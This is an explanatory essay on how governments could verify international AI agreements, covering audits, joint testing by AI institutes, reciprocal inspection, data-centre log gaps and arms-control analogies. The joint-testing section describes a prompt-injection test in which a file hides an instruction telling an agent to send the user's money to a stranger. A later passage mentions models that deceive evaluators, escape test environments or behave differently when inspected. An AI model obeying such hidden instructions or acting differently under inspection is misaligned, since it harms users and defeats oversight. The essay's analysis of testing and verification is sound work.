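Even with a flawless cryptographic proof about a model, a foreign government still has to decide whether to believe the audit that approved the model. Legislators write national audit laws to catch a company that deceives its regulator, but a foreign government also has to consider that the regulator may be mistaken, underfunded or helping the company cheat.

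A regulator's mistake can spread to other countries that rely on its approval. In 2017 aviation authorities in many countries largely accepted the US Federal Aviation Administration's approval of the Boeing 737 MAX. The agency had left much of the checking to Boeing and did not fully understand a new flight-control system. After two crashes killed 346 people, European regulators reviewed the design themselves before letting the aircraft fly again.

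Funding is a problem for AI testing. American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers released one, according to Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, yet the main US testing centre's budget is about a sixth of its British counterpart's.

An auditor's complicity is the hardest failure to detect because the paperwork can all be in order. The director of a Moscow laboratory accredited by the World Anti-Doping Agency ran the drug testing at the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi. Laboratory staff there, with help from the Russian security service, passed athletes' urine samples through a hole in the wall and swapped them for clean ones.

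### What a foreign government needs

The two countries first need a common standard, so that "tested" and "passed" mean the same thing in both. Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies* notes that firms in the growing business of AI auditing want a globally recognised benchmark, but none exists. Until one does, officials will receive foreign audit results based on a standard that isn't their own.

The official also has to know who did the audit, who paid for it and who can disqualify an auditor for bad work. A name and a certificate are not enough if the official cannot see the evidence. For example, METR's assessment of Anthropic is so heavily redacted that a foreign ministry has almost nothing to examine and can use the conclusion only if it trusts METR.

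Repeating the test is the best remedy for doubts about the auditor. The International Olympic Committee keeps athletes' samples for years, and when it retested some from the 2008 and 2012 Games with better methods, it caught more than 100 athletes who had passed the first time. Repeating an AI audit would require the developer to keep the exact version of the model with its prompts and filters, and the auditor to keep the questions and scoring software. Dong, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, makes a similar case in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* for replicable third-party tests and for records that reveal tampering.

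Finally, people who know about a violation need a safe way to report it. The Russian doping scheme came to light largely because insiders talked, and several of them had to leave the country. The United Nations brief on verification adds that protected employees can credibly confirm an employer's true claims. But most whistleblower laws cover reports to domestic authorities. American law protects someone who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official to report a suspected violation. An engineer who told a Chinese ministry would have no such protection and could face prosecution for economic espionage. An international agreement would have to name a recipient abroad to whom employees could lawfully report violations.

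### Recognising another country's audits

Under mutual recognition, each government accepts the other's audits instead of repeating them. The United States and the European Union do this for inspections of medicine factories. The US Food and Drug Administration assessed the inspectorate of every EU member state before relying on it, and finished these assessments in July 2019. Each side can still ask for the other's inspection reports, or send its own inspectors if it has doubts.

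AI regulators could copy this arrangement, but there would need to be inspectorates for them to assess. California's register of auditors does not start until 2029, and the EU's AI Office is still reviewing its first replies from developers.

Robert Trager, an Oxford researcher on AI governance, proposes a quicker option in a December 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay. An international body would set safety standards and certify the countries that meet them, without inspecting companies. It would be modeled on the Financial Action Task Force, which judges whether countries' laws and regulators prevent money laundering. The G7 created the task force in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration. It now has 40 members, and about 200 jurisdictions have promised to apply its standards, largely because banks avoid countries on its blacklist. Members of an AI body could similarly refuse to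 sell chips, chipmaking machines or cloud services to a country that failed to meet its standards.

Trager points out that a state can learn whether American law requires incident reports without sending inspectors to California, because the laws are public. Reading the laws shows whether a standard has been adopted, but not whether it is enforced. New York's law on hiring software, for example, requires yearly audits, but an assessor would have to call the city's hotline to discover that most complaints never reached the enforcement department. The Financial Action Task Force deals with this problem by sending assessors to interview officials and grade how well the rules work. A body verifying AI commitments would have to do the same, and its assessors would need enough technical skill to tell whether a regulator had asked a developer the right questions.

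### Testing the same model together

Governments can also test a model jointly, so that none has to rely on another's results. The international network of government AI institutes published the results of three such exercises between November 2024 and July 2025.

| | First exercise | Second exercise | Third exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | United States, UK and Singapore, with advice from other members | Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and UK | The same nine as in the second |
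| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | Two unnamed models as agents, two others as judges |
| Subject | School mathematics, reading comprehension, general knowledge in 14 languages | Safety in ten languages | Fraud and data leaks in nine languages; cybersecurity |

The three institutes chose well-known public tests for the first exercise to learn whether they would get the same results. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that their results differed at first.

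| Score, % | Singapore | UK | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, first result | 89.9 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| School mathematics, after debugging | 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| Reading comprehension | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

The mathematics test has 1,319 questions, so the gap between Singapore and the United States was about 86 answers. The institutes exchanged code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They found that they had allowed the model different amounts of text for its working and had used different methods to extract its final answer. If a treaty had set a limit of 92%, the model would have been under it in Singapore and over it in Washington because the institutes had configured the test differently.

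The gap in reading comprehension scores had a different cause. The American team asked the model to reason step by step and spent more time improving the instructions it gave the model, while the other two teams used basic instructions. The gap did not come from an error that shared code could correct. Governments that want comparable results have to agree on how much effort evaluators should put into getting a model to perform well, or report a range of scores for different amounts of effort.

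*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes the second exercise, in which Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages. An AI model judged the answers, and each institute had people check those judgements in its own language. The models' safeguards worked better in some languages than in others, and the AI judge's reliability also varied by language. A country that relied only on English results could therefore be wrong about how a model treats its own citizens.

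Not every country that took part in the exercise could verify the results independently. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) examines Kenya's role and classifies the exercise as "extractive collaboration". Kenyan experts reviewed the answers in Kiswahili and wrote that part of the analysis. Others chose the models and decided what to measure, and the records contain no provision entitling the Kenyans to rerun the tests. If Singapore had tested the wrong version of a model, Kenya would have had no way to notice.

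The third exercise tested agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists 158 tasks on fraud and data leaks, ten of which Kenya wrote. Singapore again ran the main tests, but France and South Korea ran their own variations. The UK led the cybersecurity tests, and the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran them, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

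The participants had to agree on what counts as safe agent behaviour. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a file, and the file contains a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. Under the rules, an agent that ignores the instruction and finishes the summary passes, but one that refuses the task fails. If an agent finished 70 of 100 such tasks safely, refused 20 and obeyed the hidden instruction in 10, its pass rate would be 70%. A country that regarded refusal as safe would report 90% from the same transcripts. The exercise also measured how often the AI judges disagreed with human reviewers. Seah and colleagues consider the scores less important than the lessons about method.

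China did not take part in any of the three exercises, and the lists of participants for the second and third do not include the United States. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* reports that the network changed its name and mandate after a meeting in December 2025 to focus on the science of measurement. The network can help governments agree on how to test models, which mutual recognition requires, but it can test only the models that developers release or hand over.

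### Neighbours who inspect each other

Reciprocal inspection gives each government direct access to the other's sites. Argentina and Brazil have done this with their nuclear plants for more than three decades. They were rivals under military rule, and both built uranium enrichment plants outside international safeguards. After civilian governments took over in the 1980s, their presidents began visiting each other's formerly secret plants. In 1991 the two countries agreed to use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes and set up the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC).

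ABACC sends Argentine inspectors to Brazilian plants and Brazilian inspectors to Argentine ones. Most of the inspectors work for their own country's nuclear organisations and answer to ABACC only while on a mission. This keeps the agency small and gives it inspectors who understand the technology and have a national interest in looking carefully. A commission with two members from each country governs the agency.

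Argentina and Brazil could agree to overlook each other's violations, so other countries wanted an additional check. Under an agreement signed in 1991, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) also inspects their plants and reaches its own conclusions. Its inspections helped make ABACC's work useful to outsiders. Neither country had adopted the IAEA's Additional Protocol, but in 2011 the countries that export nuclear technology agreed to accept such a regional arrangement in its place, for the time being, when they consider selling enrichment equipment.

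Disputes over secrets have still arisen under the system. In 2004 Brazil put panels around the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant to hide their design, and IAEA inspectors objected. The inspectors eventually agreed to let the centrifuges stay covered in return for seeing more of the surrounding pipes and equipment. Harack and colleagues call this kind of problem the transparency-security trade-off, because enough access to show compliance may also reveal secrets that a rival could exploit.

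The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) suggests that inspectors could visit data centres to count chips, look for tampering and audit security, under an arrangement like the American-Russian one for nuclear weapons. The United States and China could both offer such visits, but a country like Kenya could not offer much in return for a visit to an American laboratory. Reciprocal inspection would therefore leave most of the world depending on what the two powers chose to share.

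### An international secretariat

A permanent staff that answers to all the members would give smaller countries more say. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency to harmonise and monitor national rules, which could include regular reports on how data centres are used. Scholefield and colleagues propose that a network of national institutes oversee audits of a developer's models, security and management. The network could pause development if the risks were unacceptable, a power that no existing AI body has across borders.

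Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) want the United States and China to lead a group of states that limits the size of AI training runs. Verification is central to their proposal because the parties do not trust each other. *Article VII*, a similar draft treaty article from If Anyone Builds It, would let an international agency send inspectors, install cameras and repeat declared work at its own facility.

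*Look to the Skies* doubts that an agency modelled on the IAEA could verify AI commitments, because people can easily copy AI software. It prefers the approach of the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets common technical standards and leaves national regulators to enforce them. The objection is strong for finished models but weaker for large data centres, where inspectors can count chips and measure power.

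Governments have not agreed on who would host a secretariat. In September 2026, they brought at least half a dozen ideas to the UN General Assembly, including a Turkish proposal for a convention and calls from Germany and Singapore for compulsory testing and incident reports. That July, China and 28 other countries founded the World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Tech Policy Press' *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*. The United States would probably be reluctant to give inspection rights to a body founded by China.

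| Arrangement | Who checks | What a foreign government has to trust | Closest working example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual recognition | The other country's regulator or auditors | Their honesty and skill | US-EU inspections of medicine factories |
| Joint testing | Experts from several governments | That the developer supplied the right model | Exercises of the AI institutes |
| Reciprocal inspection | Inspectors from the other party | That the host shows them every relevant site | ABACC |
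| International secretariat | Staff who answer to all members | The staff, and the members who vote on their findings | IAEA |

### Methods and motives for US-China verification

Any of these inspectors would also need methods that both sides accept. Shih and colleagues, a group of twelve that includes American and Chinese researchers, discuss oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based approaches. These correspond roughly to methods that already exist or are under development. Auditors, inspectors and regulators carry out oversight, proofs include cryptographic commitments and zero-knowledge proofs, and infrastructure includes chips that sign reports, power meters and jointly guarded data centres.

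Shih and colleagues regard the approaches as complementary. If a data centre's log has a gap, for example, a meter can show that the chips were busy and a proof can confirm what a declared job produced, but an inspector has to ask the operator why the log stopped. The approaches also differ in what a rival must trust. China might accept an American company's mathematical proof, since Chinese experts can check it themselves, but reject a report signed by an American chip. Neither country is likely to accept a sealed device that the other designed alone, so Shih and colleagues want the two to develop verification methods through research that both trust.

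Governments also need a reason to accept inspection. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, the law professors Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each country. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they propose achieving this restraint through limits that others can verify, report on and independently audit. The limits would apply to how companies develop and deploy frontier AI.

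A small calculation with invented values shows how much the first claim depends on the second. Suppose that mutual restraint is worth 3 to each country, an open race is worth 1, and a secret lead is worth 5. If the other side detects cheating with probability p and then starts to race, cheating is worth

5(1 − p) + 1 × p = 5 − 4p.

The expected payoff from cheating is less than 3 only if p, the chance of detection, is above 50%. If a secret lead were worth 9, p would have to be above 75%. President Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). A government that believes this will value a secret lead very highly, so deterring it from cheating would require a correspondingly high chance of detection.

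### An unexplained gap in a data centre's records

Suppose the United States and China have agreed to declare every training run above 10²⁶ operations. At one data centre with 100,000 H100 chips, the job log is blank for 100 hours, although the power meters show that the chips were busy. At 40% utilisation, the missing 10 million chip-hours would provide about a seventh of the operations needed to reach the threshold. The gap does not prove a violation, but about seven gaps of that size could hide an undeclared training run above the threshold.

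Asked to clarify the gap, the operator says that a storage failure erased the log and that the chips were serving customers at the time. To judge this explanation, the verifier needs to know how often honest operators lose their logs. Suppose 20 of 1,000 data centres hide forbidden work, and all 20 have a gap like this. If a tenth of the 980 honest ones also have such a gap, there are 118 data centres with gaps, 98 of them honest. The chance that this operator cheated is then 20 ÷ 118, or about 17%.

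Under mutual recognition, the case could easily stall here, because the foreign government can question only the home regulator, which may pass on the operator's explanation without checking it. If the foreign government receives only a summary of the audit, it might never learn of the gap. Joint testing would not reveal the gap either, because the testers have access to models but not logs. They could test every model the developer has declared and find nothing wrong, even if the blank hours were spent on an undeclared model.

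The verifier asks to see customers' bills and network records and to rerun a sample of the work. Suppose 90% of honest operators can produce convincing evidence, and 20% of cheats can forge it. Of the 118 operators with gaps, about 88 honest ones and four cheats will satisfy the verifier, so an operator that passes has about a 4% chance of being a cheat. About ten honest operators and 16 cheats will not, so an operator that fails has about a 62% chance of being one.

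Reciprocal inspectors or a secretariat could do this work if the agreement let them into the building and the host cooperated. The host might refuse because the customers include its own intelligence services. Managed access could help, for example by letting inspectors compare total usage with bills with customers' names removed. But the verifier would learn little from a refusal, since honest and dishonest hosts could both have reasons to refuse.

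Someone now has to decide whether a 62% chance of cheating is enough to declare a breach. If the verifier declares a breach whenever an operator fails to explain a gap, it will be wrong in more than a third of these cases. If it waits for near certainty, most of the 16 cheats will escape. The parties can settle this in advance by choosing a standard of proof and by allowing a finding of "unable to conclude", which does not clear the operator.

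Reciprocal inspection is likely to stall at this stage. Each side would have equal weight in a joint commission, and the accused government would be unlikely to agree that it had broken the rules. A secretariat could publish a technical finding without the host's consent, but member states would normally vote on whether the finding amounts to a breach. The IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025 but did not refer the finding to the Security Council until September 2026.

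*Article VII* avoids the argument about guilt by requiring owners to switch off their chips if the agency cannot get sufficient assurance that the chips are not doing forbidden work. Inspectors then confirm that the chips stay off. This rule gives operators a strong incentive to keep good logs, but it would also punish the ten honest operators who could not explain their gaps. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, 100,000 idle chips would cost $4.8 million a day, and a rival could raise doubts just to slow a competitor. Governments might accept the rule more readily if it first shut down only part of a site and compensated operators who later proved innocent.

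The parties can start responding before anyone is certain of a violation. After the first unexplained gap, they could require a second, independent log and more frequent inspections. If gaps continued, they could stop the site's expansion or suspend shipments of new chips to it. Trager's trade restrictions would come later, if a government protected the operator.

A secretariat would probably get no further if the host were the United States or China, since either could veto Security Council action. Trade restrictions would also be costly for countries that depend on American models or Chinese manufacturing. If one of the two powers broke the limit, the most believable penalty may be that the other would stop observing it too. That threat could deter a large violation, but carrying it out over 100 missing hours would end the agreement for both.

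## Where the comparison with arms control fails

The steps in this example, from an unexplained gap to a disputed finding, come from nuclear inspections, and most proposals for verifying AI commitments also borrow from arms control, with good reason. Advanced AI chips, like enriched uranium, are scarce physical objects that very few suppliers can make. Harack and colleagues consider chips easier to control than data and algorithms, the other main ingredients of AI, because chips are physical. Rival states have also verified limits on their most dangerous weapons when they trusted each other very little.

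A large cluster of chips is even easier to find than nuclear material. Eight kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for a bomb, takes up little more space than a drinks can. A hundred thousand AI chips fill a large building and use as much electricity as tens of thousands of homes.

States have rarely managed to limit weapons by agreement. Some of the reasons also apply to AI, which adds several difficulties of its own.

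### When inspections expose a state to attack

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why states keep paying for arms races when an agreement would leave both sides better off. Fear of cheating only partly explains this, because a state could prove its honesty by letting inspectors go anywhere. But inspectors with that much access also learn things that would help an enemy, a problem known as the transparency-security trade-off.

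Coe and Vaynman model two states, one that might arm in secret and one that monitors it. Leaving out a small discount for delay, the first state keeps its promise if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds within one period, and τ is the chance that monitoring catches a programme that hasn't yet succeeded. S is the benefit of the agreement, which the state loses if the other side discovers the programme. G is what the state would gain from the new weapon, and k is the cost of trying to build it. With invented values of λ = 0.1, S = 10, G = 60 and k = 1, the condition becomes 1 + 9τ ≥ 5, so monitoring must catch at least 44% of programmes that haven't yet succeeded.

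Inspectors' access also has an upper limit, because the more the monitoring state learns, the more it could gain by using that knowledge in an attack or an arms race. Beyond some point, it would rather do so than keep the agreement. Suppose that point comes when inspectors have enough access to catch 60% of attempts to cheat. Any level of access that catches between 44% and 60% then suits both sides. If the point comes at 30%, no level of inspection is acceptable to both, although both would prefer an agreement to an arms race.

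Coe and Vaynman give the example of Iraq, which had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The security office that had hidden the weapons also protected Saddam Hussein. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated the inspection teams. American officials wrongly took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, which contributed to the 2003 invasion. Officials verifying an AI agreement could make the same mistake about a government that keeps inspectors out of a data centre because its intelligence service works there.

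Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspections, because spies could easily see a battleship under construction. They failed to set limits on armies and air forces, which would have needed inspectors. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how low its military stocks were.

States can sometimes reduce the trade-off by designing verification carefully. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept such inspections itself. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 succeeded with narrower access. Coe and Vaynman suggest that states could also use a trusted third party that reports only whether a state complied, or better sensors outside the country. Such sensors are less useful for AI than they were for missiles, because a satellite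 can't detect what a chip is calculating.

### Telling civilian and military uses apart

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe later compared 24 weapons technologies on two scales to see which are hardest to limit. The first scale is how easily an observer can distinguish military from civilian uses, which determines how much inspection an agreement needs. The second is how widely armies and industry use the technology. This matters because inspectors of a widely used technology see more secrets unrelated to the agreement.

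| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles from the 1970s: the best prospects for agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements with few or no inspections |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones and, since 1970, space technology: almost no agreements |

Nuclear technology is better suited to inspection than AI. Inspectors need close access to enrichment plants because civilian and military ones look alike, but they learn little there about a country's tanks or radar. States could therefore tolerate the intrusion.

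Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the worst group for arms control, because military and civilian AI will look alike and armies and companies will use it for almost everything. Daley, writing in War on the Rocks in August 2026, places the largest data centres between fixed missiles and biotechnology. A training cluster is a big industrial site that needs power, cooling and scarce chips. But the same machines may serve commercial customers, intelligence analysts and the army, and all their work looks much the same from outside.

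Daley's position is more convincing for large training clusters, and Vaynman and Volpe's for AI in weapons. A technology's place on the scales can also change. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because military missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. By the 1970s military missiles were in underground silos and easy to recognise. Harack and colleagues advise states to keep AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible, which could have a similar effect. This would be somewhat less convenient for armies, and they may refuse if they come to depend on the same commercial data centres as everyone else.

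### Why better monitoring can reveal more secrets

New technology should make inspections less intrusive, since a sensor can replace a person walking through the building. Daley agrees but argues that it can also make them more intrusive, because the software that detects a forbidden training run can extract other secrets from the same data.

If a data centre sends a rival hourly readings of its power use, the readings may show whether a long training run took place. They may also show how often the laboratory starts an experiment, how often its chips fail and how quickly it could switch to military work. By combining them with satellite images, job advertisements and published papers, the rival may be able to estimate when the next model will be ready. It can also store the readings and analyse them again in five years with better AI.

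Daley thinks these problems make one another worse. More monitoring exposes more secrets, so the inspected state demands filters. Filters leave some doubt, which domestic opponents of the agreement use to demand more monitoring. The proposed solution is "filterability", meaning the inspected state can check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on, instead of relying on their promise to ignore what they shouldn't see. Daley thinks it is unproven that this would work against a determined state.

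Filters can reduce the exposure considerably. A year of hourly readings contains 8,760 numbers, while a closed device that reports "within the limit" or "over the limit" once a month releases only 12 results. The confidential techniques developed for AI models and nuclear warheads are meant to do something similar. But the rival then has to trust the device, because it can't see the underlying readings.

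### Difficulties particular to AI

Inspectors can check a state's uranium against its records because a state that gives away a kilogram has a kilogram less, whereas a developer that copies a model still has the original. Copying a one-terabyte model takes about 13 minutes over a connection of ten gigabits a second. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) notes that American companies such as Airbnb use Chinese models whose weights anyone can download, and that American officials accept industry reports of Chinese developers stealing models. No inspector could recover all the copies. Supporters of verification reply that an agreement can limit training, before there is anything to copy, and that serving a large model to millions of people still takes many chips. Their reply is weaker for a model that a criminal could run on a few machines.

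The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb depends mainly on physics, and the IAEA has used the same figure of 8 kg for decades. The computation needed for a given AI ability, however, keeps falling as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict dangerous AI research as well as large training runs. Restricting research addresses the cause, but verifiers would have to monitor scientists and small experiments, which is about as hard as monitoring a biology laboratory. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume fast algorithmic progress and still think states could verify rules for data centres. Even so, a limit that inspectors can check may no longer prevent the danger.

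Governments own nuclear weapons, but companies train the leading AI models, which both helps and hinders verification. Coe and Vaynman's theory suggests that private ownership should help, because inspectors in a civilian firm see fewer military secrets than inspectors on a base. Chemical companies accepted inspections under managed access. But an AI laboratory's training methods are what a rival state wants, unlike a chemical firm's recipe for ink, which has little strategic value. A government must also be able to make its own companies comply. Before the September 2026 summit, an account linked to Chinese state media said that substantive talks could begin only after the United States showed that safety rules worked on American developers, according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026).

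Arms-control inspectors usually look for a forbidden object, such as a missile, but with AI, governments may want to forbid a behaviour. The Indian Express reports that Chinese safety guidance now covers models that deceive evaluators, break out of test environments or improve themselves. To let inspectors check behaviour, Baker and colleagues propose first establishing which model, data and code a developer used, then running agreed tests on them. The first step resembles identifying a warhead, but the second has no close equivalent in arms control, because a model, unlike a warhead, may act differently when it detects that it is being inspected.

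The most serious difference may be that a lead in AI could be decisive. When two countries each have more than a thousand deployed warheads, a secret extra 50 hardly changes the balance. If AI speeds up AI research, a small lead might grow until the other side can't catch up. Daley points out that the leading country would then have little reason to give its rival early warning of what it is training. The country behind has its own objection. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China will not sign an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual deal. Some American proposals have conflicting aims. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues) calls for faster work on verification and also a longer American lead, partly to increase American leverage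 in negotiations.

History partly supports Salib. In 1922 Japan accepted a limit of three tonnes of battleships for every five allowed to Britain and the United States each. It kept to this lower limit for more than a decade, then left the treaty system.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, states could agree to limit even a decisive weapon if monitoring were nearly perfect and revealed only whether they were complying. The monitoring state would learn of cheating at once and could respond as fast as it would have without the agreement, so signing would not make it less secure. This result depends on arming being only an expense, which both sides would like to avoid. But training an AI model also produces something companies can sell, and a country making money from the race has less to gain by stopping. Rivals would have a stronger reason to agree if they both feared losing control of their own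 models, because being ahead would not protect against that.

### Three inspections or seven

No verification system removes all doubt, so governments have to decide how much they can accept. In the 1963 test-ban talks, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Each visit to the site of a suspicious tremor would have increased confidence in the ban but also created an opportunity for spying.

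Science could not settle the dispute, as a simple example shows. Suppose 50 unexplained tremors occurred each year, five of them were secret tests, and inspectors chose sites at random. Three visits would give them a 28% chance of reaching at least one test site, and seven visits a 55% chance. A seismologist could calculate both figures but not say whether 28% was enough to deter cheating, or whether the additional 27 percentage points justified four more visits by foreign inspectors. Those answers depended on how much each government feared secret tests and spies.

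The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the treaty's wording, and the negotiations for a complete ban failed. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests and banned only those in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where both sides could detect violations without inspectors.

### David Sacks and the researchers

In September 2026 David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, rejected the comparison with Cold War arms control altogether. "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," he said of China's commitments in a Fox News interview quoted by the Associated Press. Sacks was the White House "AI czar" until May and still co-chaired the president's council of science and technology advisers, according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. But in Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' says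 US, China could find AI common ground*, published in May, he called talks with China on common interests worthwhile, though he expected limited results.

Sacks is largely right that states can't yet verify rules on what data centres may compute. Harack and colleagues agree, and Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around chip-based and sensor-based methods until research advances. But states can already check some cruder commitments. David (in Somerville) (2026), who disclaims expertise, writes in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a pause in training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. The reasoning is sound, because a closed data centre is much easier to check than one that is running permitted work. Such a pause would also be extremely expensive, since the same data centres serve customers. Democratic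 congressman Ro Khanna wants a less drastic agreement that checks what data centres are doing with "enforceable and verifiable tools" (CBS News' *Rep. Ro Khanna says "international agreement" on AI is needed with China*), but those tools still need work.

The main factual disagreement is therefore about whether serious effort could make data-centre rules verifiable in the next few years. Harack and colleagues think it could. They may be too optimistic, since much of the necessary equipment does not exist and nobody has tested any of it against a state that controls the data centre. Baker and colleagues propose pilot programmes and simulated attacks, which could settle much of this question without any agreement between the two governments. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, draws the same lesson from nuclear history and urges experts to do the technical work before a political opportunity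 appears.

Two other factual questions are harder to test. The first is what China would do under an agreement with inspections. Sacks believes that China would race ahead if the United States paused, and says Beijing has already rejected a slowdown. Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, told a Beijing conference that the two countries should build up their dialogue on AI. Neither statement answers the question. The second is how long a lead lasts. In June, Sacks put the American lead at six to nine months and said that "every month counts", according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*.

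Even if both sides agreed on how well the instruments work, they could disagree about whether that is good enough. The earlier calculation of the payoff from cheating gave mutual restraint a value of 3. With other invented values for a secret lead and an open race, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating is

(lead − 3) ÷ (lead − race)

| Value of a secret lead | Value of an open race | Chance of detection needed |
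|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 80% |
| 21 | 1 | 90% |
| 21 | 2.5 | 97% |

Someone who thinks an open race would be dangerous and a lead temporary is near the top of the table, and could accept fairly modest monitoring. Sacks is probably nearer the bottom. He values every month of the lead, thinks developers can manage the risks, and told CBS News that public fear of AI was "becoming a panic". To someone with those views, a system that catches 80% of violations looks like a trap, while a researcher worried about losing control of AI may see it as much better than none. Panda warns verifiers against planning for the worst case, and a government that insists on certainty will never find an acceptable agreement. But accepting too much doubt could do serious harm if a lead did turn out to be decisive.

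Governments that can't agree on an acceptable level of doubt could leave out whatever they can't verify, as the negotiators of the 1963 nuclear test ban treaty did. An AI agreement might cover large data centres and exclude small clusters, algorithms and weapons. AI developers could then put more effort into whatever the agreement left out. The 1963 treaty ended American and Soviet tests in the atmosphere, but both countries moved their testing underground and carried out more tests after the treaty than before it.
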